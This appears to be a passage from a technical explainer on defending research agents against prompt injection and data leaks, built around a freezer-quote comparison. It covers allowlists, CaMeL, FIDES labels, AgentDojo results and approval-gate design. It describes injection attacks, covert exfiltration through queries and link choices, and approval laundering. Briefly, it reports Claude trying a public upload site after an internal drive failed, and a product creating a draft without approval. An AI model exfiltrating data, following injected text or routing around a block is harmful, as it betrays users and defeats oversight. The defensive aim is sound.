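The fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so a request with the attacker's key fails. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. Anthropic also observes that the standard isolation software worked in this incident and that the failure was in the part Anthropic had built itself.

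The same reasoning applies to any entry on a list. If the firm lists a large storage service because it keeps its own files there, an agent may be able to upload the quotes to a stranger's account on that service. A supplier's website may have product pages for the agent to read and a contact form through which it could send something. An entry should therefore specify the operation and the account as well as the address. OpenAI's Codex supports part of this by letting developers set both the permitted domains and the permitted types of web request, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

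An allowlist entry can also admit more sites than its author intended. According to *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude's fetch tool, a listed domain automatically includes its subdomains, so an entry for a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain would admit every customer's site. Developers can list a narrower path instead. The documentation also warns about addresses that replace a letter with a nearly identical one from another alphabet, which a person checking the list would probably not notice.

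### The open web

A coding agent may need only a few known servers, but nobody can list in advance every page the freezer comparison will require, because a useful one may be on a specialist's blog the analyst has never heard of. Developers have found several partial solutions.

One option is to keep separate allowlists for reading and for sending. The freezer agent can read almost any public page but can email only one person. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for ChatGPT's most restrictive setting, makes a similar distinction in its advice to administrators. It rates a write action in a trusted app as high-risk if an outsider might see its effect, and medium-risk if only trusted people can. Reading is a less dangerous route for leaking data, but it can still supply private data that another action then leaks.

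A request for a page can itself carry data, and separate lists don't prevent this. Anthropic's fetch tool can therefore open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, not ones that Claude composes. According to the documentation at the time of Claude 4.6, these included addresses in the output of the developer's own tools.

In *Claude API*, Willison considers this the most protective of the tool's rules, because common attacks rely on the agent writing private data into a new address. He also points out that the rule leaves a gap, because untrusted text can enter through the user's messages or the developer's tools. In the freezer run, read_file is such a tool, so the agent would be allowed to open a link in a supplier's quote. Paul's attack on Claude's memories showed that an agent can leak information even through its choice among a fixed set of links. The freezer policy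 avoids both routes by accepting only addresses that the analyst typed or a search returned. If a manufacturer's page refers to a data sheet, the agent has to search for it by name, which takes an extra step and sometimes fails.

Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Developers can cap the number of fetches, but there is no default cap. Willison considers a list of permitted domains much stronger protection, provided none of them can be used to send data out.

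According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), an agent may load a link automatically only if the exact address is in the company's index of public web addresses. The crawler that builds the index has no access to users' conversations, so an address in it probably doesn't contain anything from the user's conversation. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the link. OpenAI chose this approach over relying on a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

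This check works better for research than a list of allowed sites because an obscure blog passes as easily as a famous newspaper. However, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to sites that ask OpenAI not to catalogue them. A small firm can't easily copy the method, because asking an outside index about an address that contains a price would disclose the price. The check guarantees only that the address contains no private data. The page may still contain false information, and the agent's choice between indexed pages may still reveal something.

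Search queries need a different check, since most useful queries have never appeared anywhere before. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a mechanism called Safe Url, which covers both searches and page visits in deep research. It tries to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. When it does, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Unlike comparing two addresses, this check requires judging where information came from, and it may miss a price that the agent has rephrased.

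Lockdown Mode avoids that judgement by limiting ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server receives nothing, but the stored copies may be old or missing. OpenAI introduced the mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. Willison welcomes the limits because they are deterministic and don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could fool. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

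Lockdown Mode disables deep research, so people who need both live research and private files have to accept one of the weaker checks or do the two kinds of work in separate runs. It doesn't automatically disable every connected app in a company's workspace, so administrators still have to choose which apps and actions to permit.

### How allowlists decay

Narrow allowlists tend to widen over time, because every refusal interrupts someone's work and a broader rule ends the interruptions. The best data come from Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking.

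Many of these rules exclude almost nothing. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of users allow any shell command, and that another 43 per cent allow a programming language's interpreter, such as Python. A Python program can delete files, read credentials or contact a server, so a rule that permits Python permits nearly everything that the shell does. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these percentages refer to all active users or only to those who had written a rule. If they refer to all active users, 48 per cent had effectively removed the limit; if they refer only to those with a rule, about 24 per cent of all active users had. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

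Users of a research agent rarely write shell rules, but they could widen a policy in the same way. After approving several emails to different colleagues, the analyst might permit every address at the firm, including mailing lists with outside members. After a few blocked pages, an administrator might let the fetch tool open any URL. Each change solves a real problem, but either person might forget to reverse it.

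In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so that its software reviewer still checks those commands. The rules apply again when the user leaves that mode. Progent offers a more general remedy by letting an organisation write fixed policies that take priority over those for individual tasks. A lower policy can't allow a call that a higher one forbids. If the firm forbids email to outside addresses at the top level, the analyst can still choose which colleagues may receive email but can't add a supplier.

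The policy must also be stored where an attacker can't change it. Claude Code used to read settings from a project's folder before asking whether the user trusted it, so opening a project downloaded from a stranger could run the stranger's commands. Anthropic now delays reading these settings until the user agrees. For the same reason, the freezer policy shouldn't be a file in the folder of quotes, where a supplier's document might replace it.

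The simplest way to keep permissions from gradually widening is to have the policy expire when the run ends. An exception the analyst made for the freezers then doesn't carry over to next month's comparison of centrifuges. The analyst has to name the folder and the recipient again, but this takes less time than working out later who else could have received the quotes.

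## Separating the reading of untrusted text from the power to act

A hidden instruction in a quote could prompt a search that hints at a rival's price. The freezer policy can't stop this because the harness has no record of what prompted a call.

Another kind of control depends on what the agent has read. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must not cause harm later either, for example through a link that contains private data. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so their designs limit what an agent can do.

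### The Rule of Two

The simplest version is a rule of thumb for developers. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C is broader than his condition that the agent can send data out. An agent that can delete files has property C even if it can't send anything.

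Meta says an agent should not work autonomously if its task needs all three properties in one session. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them. The freezer agent has all three. One of Meta's examples is a web research assistant with only A and C. It runs in a browser without the user's logged-in sessions and gets little private information beyond the request. Such an assistant could compare the freezers' published specifications but not the quotes.

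The rule is easy to apply but coarse, because it treats the agent as a single component. It also counts human confirmation as a limit on C, although Meta warns that a user may confirm blindly. Other designs divide the agent so that the component that reads untrusted text cannot act.

### A plan fixed before reading

In the plan-then-execute design, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the harness executes only that list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the result to the boss's address. Someone who plants an instruction in a calendar entry can change the text of the email, but can't add a recipient or a third step.

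For the freezers, the plan might be to open the quotes, run four searches, fetch the top five results from each, write a summary and email it to the colleague. A reseller's page can't add a call that sends the quotes elsewhere, but it can corrupt the summary. If the plan lets the agent fill in a search query from a quote, text in the quote can influence the query. If a page mentions a compressor recall, the agent can't look it up, because the plan has no step for that.

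### Readers that return only limited answers

A stricter design, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call map-reduce, gives each document to a separate model that can't take any harmful action. The harness accepts only answers in a fixed form. In the freezer run, a separate model would read each quote and return a price, an energy figure, a temperature range and a warranty in months. An instruction hidden in a quote then can't reach the model that writes the summary. A supplier can still misstate its own figures, but it can't change what the agent records about a rival, because a different model reads the rival's quote.

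Some steps need free text, such as a paragraph comparing the warranties. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern for such steps. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can propose an email containing the variable, and the software inserts the text when it executes the call.

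### Public research before private data

The analyst can also separate the two kinds of work in time. The agent first researches the public web and saves notes while the folder stays closed. The harness then removes search, fetch and send_email for the rest of the session and opens the folder. The agent writes the comparison from the notes and the quotes, and gives it to the analyst.

Meta describes a similar one-way switch from internet access to private data. The agent must not switch back, because any later web query could contain something from the quotes. A hidden instruction may survive in the notes, so the agent may already be following an attacker when it opens the folder. The quotes stay private only because the agent can't send anything. The harness should also strip links and images from the comparison, since they could leak the quotes.

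This arrangement needs little special software, but it prevents the agent from researching questions that the quotes raise. If a supplier offers a model that the public research didn't cover, the agent can only list it as an open question. The analyst then has to decide how much to reveal in a second public run.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) extends the dual LLM pattern by having the planner write a program. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the planner sees only the user's request and trusted information such as the tool descriptions, and writes Python code for the whole task. When the code runs, tool results go into variables that the planner never reads, and a quarantined model handles steps such as summarising. The software that runs the code tracks which values each new value depends on, and checks a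 security policy before every tool call.

The program can contain branches, such as a search for list prices if a quote doesn't include prices. Untrusted text can affect which branch runs, but it can't add a branch that the planner didn't write. Computer scientists call this property control-flow integrity.

Control-flow integrity alone would not keep the quotes private. If the program already includes a search whose wording comes from the quarantined model, a hidden instruction could get that model to put prices into the query. CaMeL therefore attaches tags called capabilities to each value, and its policies use them to restrict where the value may go. For example, a policy can block an email containing private data if the recipient isn't authorised to read that data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction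 could still cause private data to be sent in a plausible message.

### Labels and the check at the call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks where data came from. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted data and U for data that an attacker may have altered. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. Information-flow control, the study of such labels, dates from the 1970s.

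When the agent derives z from x and y, the labels combine as follows:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

integrity(z) = T if x and y are both T, and U otherwise

The labels form a lattice, and z receives the join of the labels of x and y, which is the least restrictive label that respects both. Combining data can therefore never add readers or raise the level of trust. Anything a model writes inherits the combined label of everything in its input, even if the model uses only part of that input. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tracks the origins of files in the same cautious way, to show those origins to human reviewers.

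Suppose the analyst and the colleague may read every quote, and each supplier may read only its own. The first quote's readers are then {analyst, colleague, supplier 1}, and the second's are {analyst, colleague, supplier 2}. The only readers of a comparison of the two are {analyst, colleague}, so the agent may not send it to either supplier.

In its strict form, the rule permits the agent to send data d to a set of recipients R only if

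R ⊆ readers(d) and integrity(decision) = T

The decision includes the choice of tool and the choice of recipients. The text of the message may be untrusted, as it must be if the agent is to send a summary of web pages. Here is how the rule applies to the freezer run:

| Proposed call | May every recipient read the data? | Is the decision free of untrusted text? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the comparison to the colleague, as the analyst asked | Yes | Yes | Permit |
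| Email the comparison to a reseller, as a web page instructs | No | No | Refuse |
| Email the colleague again because a quote suggests it | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Send the other quotes to the third supplier, at an address from the firm's own contacts | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Search for an offer "a third below list", using a detail from a quote | No | No | Refuse |

The freezer policy missed the case in the last row. Here the phrase inherits the quote's label, and the search company isn't among the quote's readers.

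The fourth row is the overreach from the earlier example, and the harness blocks it only because the rule requires both conditions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds on FIDES but permits a send that meets either condition, on the principle that a disclosure is intentional if untrusted text played no part in the decision. That is a reasonable defence against injections, but it would allow a disclosure that neither an injection nor the user prompted.

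An ordinary agent would fail even the first row because it reads the quotes itself, so every later decision counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing a tool result in a variable if showing it to the planner would make the planner's label more restrictive. The planner can then ask a quarantined model a question about the variable, such as whether a quote includes delivery, and get the answer in a fixed form. FIDES adds the answer's type to the answer's label, so a developer can permit decisions that depend on an untrusted yes or no but forbid those that depend on an untrusted paragraph.

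The planner can also open the variable and read all of it. Doing so makes the planner's context untrusted, and the harness blocks any later call that requires a trusted decision. CaMeL's planner doesn't have this option because it writes the program before there are any results to read.

FIDES tracks data that passes directly into a call, but an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes, as in Paul's attack on Claude's memories. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any call with a publicly visible effect after the agent had read private data.

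Someone also has to supply the labels. In their tests, Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but a folder of PDFs has neither. If an administrator marks the folder as readable by everyone, the confidentiality check will let the agent send the quotes to anyone.

### Security and completed work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, using GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still open variables and continue. With the checks, no injection succeeded against either agent. These counts exclude cases that the researchers believed AgentDojo had misjudged, including three for FIDES with checks.

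The checks also stopped legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered part of the loss in three of the four settings. Many of the remaining failures were on tasks that the policy is designed to block. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o had difficulty using variables. Replacing it with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed from 41 to 68 per cent.

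Two research groups re-tested CaMeL in 2026. In June, *SecureClaw* (2026) compared it with Progent and with SecureClaw, the paper's own system, on the full AgentDojo set:

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Progent | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 |

CaMeL had the best security but completed half as many tasks as the others. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, who had to adapt CaMeL's released code to the test, so it may understate what CaMeL can do. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in task completion at up to 30 per cent in the original evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES.

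*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. The paper's own agent, Randori, always keeps its checks on. It completed about as many of these tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The number of tasks lost to policy checks therefore depends partly on the agent's design and the model.

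Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons leave out a burden of the unprotected agent, which in practice asks a person to approve each consequential action. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, they counted how many approvals each agent would need on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. An agent that asked about every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average over five repetitions of the benchmark. Asking only when a label check failed reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

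The Prudentia system tells the planner about the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid plans that would need approval. Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for the basic agent. No people took part in the experiment, so the researchers assumed that a person would approve the necessary actions and stop any that came from an attack.

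Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, or vouch for its content. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But if the user overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, the endorsement also lets the agent carry out that instruction as trusted.

### Gaps in the tracking

A guarantee based on labels holds only where the software tracks every flow of information, and Garby and colleagues describe one that CaMeL misses. In the freezer example, a program might set a public variable to "cheap" and include a line that changes it to "expensive" if the quoted price is above 5,000 euros. Otherwise, that line never runs and CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as private. A search that depends on the variable would then reveal that the price is 5,000 euros or less.

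They found another leak in how CaMeL retries a failed program. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of private data, the answer to one yes-or-no question. CaMeL doesn't track the retry loop, so an attacker could repeat this and recover a secret bit by bit. Garby and colleagues avoid such gaps by using a proof checker to prove properties of the software that runs the agent. Their theorem still allows some information to leak through whether a program finishes.

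CaMeL also checks each call separately. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to state rules about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually deliver the summary. It adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

Research agents often delegate work to other agents, and this can break the guarantee even if CaMeL protects each of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a database agent, a notification agent and an orchestrator that instructed them both. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database agent and the orchestrator treated the data as untrusted. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

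Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The separate channels reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the strongest models. If the freezer agent handed its email to a separate mail agent, the two agents would need the same separate channels between them.

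### When the plan depends on the reading

All these designs work best when the planner can decide what to do before anyone reads the sources. Research rarely allows that, and much of the reason for using a research agent is that it can follow up on what it reads. The analyst doesn't know at the start that one of the freezers has a faulty compressor. Preventing the agent from reacting to recall notices would protect it from false ones but also make it miss real ones.

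Fixed answer forms have the same weakness. A reader with fields for price, energy use, temperature stability and warranty has nowhere to report a recall. The developer could add a free-text field for other important information, but if the planner reads that field, a hidden instruction can reach the planner again.

CaMeL could in principle do follow-up research. The planner could write a loop that repeatedly prompts the quarantined model for the next query and passes it to the search tool. The agent would make no calls outside the program, so it would keep its control-flow integrity. But text on the web pages could influence every query after the first, and the quarantined model would write its conclusions from their results. An attacker could therefore steer the whole inquiry without violating control-flow integrity.

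FIDES lets the planner open the pages and do follow-up research, but opening them removes its power to take consequential actions. This protects the folder and the email account, but not the direction of the research. Agenda seeding, in which a seller plants a criterion that favours its own product, would pass every check because the agent only searches, reads and writes.

The published completion rates may therefore be higher than research agents would achieve. Costa and colleagues classified a task as data-dependent if the right steps depend on what the agent finds. Only 5 per cent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10 per cent of its travel tasks fell into this category, compared with about 43 per cent for Slack and 44 per cent for banking. In an open-ended research run, most steps after the first few searches are probably data-dependent.

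Even so, separating reading from acting can prevent the outcomes that are hardest to reverse. Even a very resistant model will sometimes follow an injection. But if the labels are correct and the software has no gaps, the harness blocks every forbidden call, so a page can't cause the agent to send the quotes to a reseller. A distorted summary does no damage until someone relies on it, so there is time to check it.

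Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious results of an injection. That is reasonable for an assistant that manages someone's inbox, but less so for a research agent, whose main product is its answer. If the firm is about to buy 40 freezers, a wrong recommendation could cost it more than a leaked quote.

For a small firm, the most practical of these designs is probably to do the public research before opening the folder. The analyst can then send the finished comparison by hand. A firm that wants the agent to send it can add label checks, but these will allow a summary that ranks the wrong freezer first if it goes to the colleague the analyst named. Someone still has to read the summary before the harness sends it.

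## How an approval gate works, from proposed call to executed action

In the freezer run, the approval gate is at send_email, where the harness stops so the analyst can read the comparison before it goes to the colleague. Gates like this are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them, mostly coding agents, ask for approval during a run.

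### The algorithm

The harness handles each call in this order:

1. **Intercept the call.** The model has written a call to send_email with a recipient, a subject and a body. The harness reads it but doesn't execute it.
2. **Apply the deny rules.** If one matches, the harness refuses the call without asking anyone.
3. **Apply the allow rules.** If one matches, the harness goes straight to step 7.
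4. **Save the run's state.** Any call that remains needs a person, so the harness pauses the run and stores everything required to continue it.
5. **Show the request.** The analyst sees the tool, the recipient and the full text.
6. **Bind the decision to the arguments.** An approval covers this exact call and no other.
7. **Check again.** Just before execution, the harness confirms that the call hasn't changed and that no rule now forbids it.
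8. **Execute the call and record the effect.** The log keeps what the mail server reported, along with who approved the call and when.

The harness checks deny rules first so that a broad permission can't override a specific prohibition. Suppose the analyst has allowed email to any address at the firm, but the firm forbids sending quotes to mailing lists with outside members. If the harness checked the allow rules first, it would send the quotes to such a list.

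Approval gates differ in how they handle a call that no rule covers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a design that sends every such call to a person for approval. The freezer policy refuses these calls and requires approval only for send_email. If an administrator connects a new share_file tool, the first design sends its calls to the analyst, who might approve them without understanding them. The second design refuses the calls, and somebody has to investigate why.

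### Pausing the run and showing the request

A person may take hours to answer, so the harness must be able to pause the run and resume it later. Restarting the run after approval wouldn't work, because the model would probably write a different email. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, describes a run that pauses, returns the pending calls and later resumes from the same saved state. If a second agent, working for the first, proposes the call, the request still appears on the main run. In one example, the program saves the state to disk, reloads it, collects the person's decision and resumes the run. In the freezer example, the saved state would contain text from the confidential quotes, so the file needs the same protection as the folder.

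The products that Wang and colleagues examined vary widely in how much information they show when they ask for approval. Some ask whether to allow an action without giving details, and many show the raw command. Others explain the risk or show the changes to a file line by line. The fuller displays mostly accompany file edits and plans. Requests to run a single command are the most common kind and usually show the least information.

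The analyst needs to see the complete address, because a display name such as "Kim" could belong to two people. The harness should take the address and text from the call itself, not from a description written by the model, because a hidden instruction could lead the model to describe a message to a reseller as a message to the colleague. Hossain and colleagues recommend this, as well as quoting the user's original restriction word for word so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.

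Besides a yes or no, some products let the person edit the call's arguments or return a comment to the agent. An edited email is a new call, so the harness should apply the deny rules to it again. Many products can also remember the answer. OpenAI's toolkit, for instance, lets a person approve the same tool for the rest of the run. An analyst who chose this for send_email after reading one harmless summary would approve every later email in that run without seeing it.

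### Binding an approval to the exact call

The call a person approves can differ from the one the harness executes. The agent might change the recipient while the request is waiting, or another program might replace an attached file without changing its name. This problem is known as approval laundering, and Hossain and colleagues cite research on it in coding agents.

The harness can prevent it with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the input changes. When the analyst approves the call, the harness computes

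h = H(run, tool, recipient, subject, body, attachments)

and stores h with the approval. Before execution it computes the fingerprint again from the call it is about to make, and proceeds only if the two match. The fingerprint has to cover the contents of any attachment, since a file name says nothing about what is in the file. Each approval should also work only once and expire after a set time. Otherwise the agent could send the same email fifty times, or send it a month later when the prices are out of date.

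Matching fingerprints show that the call is the same, but circumstances may have changed during the wait. The colleague may have left the firm, or the analyst may have cancelled the run. The harness therefore applies the deny rules again.

The harness should record the outcome of each call as well as its approval. If the connection to the mail server fails while an email is being sent, the harness may be unable to determine whether the email went out, and an agent that retries might send it twice. The harness should record the outcome as unknown and check the sent folder before it allows another attempt.

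### Refusal, timeout and absence

If the analyst refuses, the harness doesn't run the call, and it tells the model that a person refused and why. The rest of the work can continue, so the analyst still gets the comparison on screen. But a blocked agent may try another way, as Claude did when an upload to an internal drive failed and it tried a public site, so a refusal should cover more than the exact call refused. If the analyst refuses an email to the third supplier, the harness can block every message to that supplier for the rest of the run, and end the run if the agent keeps proposing variations.

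An approval request needs a time limit. If nobody responds before it expires, the request should count as refused, and the agent has to propose the call again. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gives an example in its developer documentation of an expense claim that waits up to seven days for approval. That may be suitable for expenses, but the limit for the freezer email should depend on how long the suppliers' offers remain valid.

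Sometimes no reviewer is available, for example when an agent runs overnight. The harness can still execute the calls that its rules allow and hold the others until a reviewer returns. The freezer agent would finish the research, save the email as a draft and stop. If the email might be urgent, the firm can name a deputy reviewer in advance. It should not switch to automatic approval when the usual reviewer is away.

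A reviewer can also be present but overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum number of reviews per person in a given period. When requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent and withdraw its tools, because refusing one call at a time may not be enough.

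### Deciding which calls need approval

Four properties of a call are useful for deciding whether to ask: whether anyone can undo it, whom it affects, how sensitive the data are, and how much money it commits. The harness can use them to sort calls into consequence classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Example for the freezer agent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays inside the run and is easy to undo | Write a working note, open a quote in the permitted folder | Allow |
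| 2 | Stays inside the firm and is easy to undo | Save a draft in the analyst's mailbox | Allow, and list it for the analyst at the end |
| 3 | Reaches another person or can't be undone | Email the summary to the colleague | Ask |
| 4 | Discloses secrets to outsiders, commits a large sum or destroys records | Send the quotes to a supplier, order 40 freezers, delete the folder | Deny |

An action's most serious property should set its class. An email that costs nothing and contains only public data still can't be recalled, so it belongs in class 3. The divisions are a matter of judgement, and a firm whose agents place orders would have to move small purchases from class 4 to class 3. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends sending an action to a person if it is new or the system has low confidence about it.

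Huang and Zhou sort actions by reversibility and impact, and warn that coarse classes block safe actions while very fine ones take too much work to maintain. People will also disagree about where a call belongs. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model classify 125 actions by a coding agent while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance. Their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, but the result is a reason for a firm to agree on its classes before a run starts.

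### Why a rule for each tool is too coarse

Many products let the user choose one setting for each tool. Consider two calls that the freezer agent might make:

| | First send_email call | Second send_email call |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The colleague the analyst named | The third supplier |
| Content | A one-page summary | The other two suppliers' quotes |
| People affected | The colleague, who expects it | Two suppliers who offered prices in confidence |
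| Can it be undone? | No, but a correction can follow | No, and the supplier now knows the prices |
| Right decision | Ask | Deny |

If the analyst sets send_email to "allow", the harness sends both. If it is set to "ask", both calls produce similar requests, and the analyst has to notice the recipient to stop the second. Setting it to "deny" stops both the leak and the task. A rule on the recipient, like the one in the freezer policy, can separate the two calls. OpenAI's toolkit supports such rules because its approval requirement can be a function that inspects a call's arguments.

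Even a call's arguments may not give the gate enough information to decide. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Misled by a hidden instruction, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv and then proposes sending that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable. The send is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier, so the gate needs a record of where the file's contents came from.

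Their monitor tracks which data went into each file and returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown. They tested it on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. Out of 120 runs with an attack, unauthorised actions took effect in 6 for Llama, down from 52, and in 7 for Qwen, down from 58. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The test involved no human review. When the monitor could see only some of the agent's actions, blocking every unknown reduced the completion rate for harmless runs to 76.7 per cent. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a statement of what is missing, because human judgement adds most in those cases.

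### Where a research run can pause

A long run offers four natural places to involve a person:

| Pause | What the person can judge | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| At the plan | Whether the agent understood the question and will use sensible criteria | Anything that a page later leads the agent to do |
| Before private data is opened | Whether the task needs the data, and what the agent has already read | Misuse of the data afterwards, if the agent can still send anything |
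| Before anything is sent | The exact recipient and text | Disclosures through earlier searches |
| Before publication | Whether the claims are sound enough for readers who can't ask the analyst | Harm from the research itself |

Misunderstandings are easiest to correct in the plan. An analyst who notices that the agent will compare household freezers can correct it with one sentence and save an hour of useless searching.

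A pause for approval before the agent opens private data works best if it covers a whole folder. Phones ask about each resource separately, which is tolerable because an app needs only a few. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent may need many pieces of data for a single request, so asking about each would defeat the purpose of automation. Asking at installation doesn't work well either, because nobody knows yet what the agent will need. In the paper's study of 205 people, the decision to share data depended on the kind of data and the context, so a request to open the folder should state how the agent will use it. The harness can also use this pause to remove the search and fetch tools before any quote enters the model's context.

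The agent should still pause before sending, even if the analyst approved the plan and the folder, because sending can cause the harm that is hardest to reverse. Publication should have a separate pause because it changes who relies on the report. The colleague knows that an agent wrote the summary and can ask about it. If the firm puts the same comparison on a website, strangers may buy freezers because of it, and the suppliers may object to its claims about them. Someone other than the analyst could reasonably decide whether to publish.

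Pauses between these points can also save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on multi-step tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. Seven disliked checking only at the end, because an early mistake could ruin everything after it. When participants found an error, they typically traced it to its origin, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. The researchers built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time, including checks and repairs. In a second study, with 48 participants, these intermediate checkpoints cut task completion time by 13.54 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them.

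In a research run, one useful checkpoint might come after the first round of searches, when the agent could list the criteria and sources it has found. A reviewer could then see an unfamiliar "door recovery index" before the agent ran fifty searches on it. But the model of Zhou and colleagues assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. An agent can't take back an email, so the gate before sending has to stay even where it slows the run.

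### How current products ask

If research products such as OpenAI's and Google's consult the user, they do so at the start, by asking clarifying questions or presenting a plan to review. OpenAI says the user can also interrupt a ChatGPT deep research run to adjust its focus or change which sources the agent may access, but the user has to be watching to do this. The user does not decide on each search in any of these steps.

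Products that act through connected apps ask more often. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five of them in late May and early June 2026:

| Product | How it asked | Problem they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | The user set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Under "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking |
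| Claude Cowork | It asked before using a folder | The user could not withdraw the permission within the app |
| ChatGPT (chat) | It asked about every action that a permission covered | The user could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | It had no permission settings for its remote browser | It opened Gmail there without asking |
| Codex | It asked by default, with automated review as an option | Automated review applied to every tool in the session or to none |

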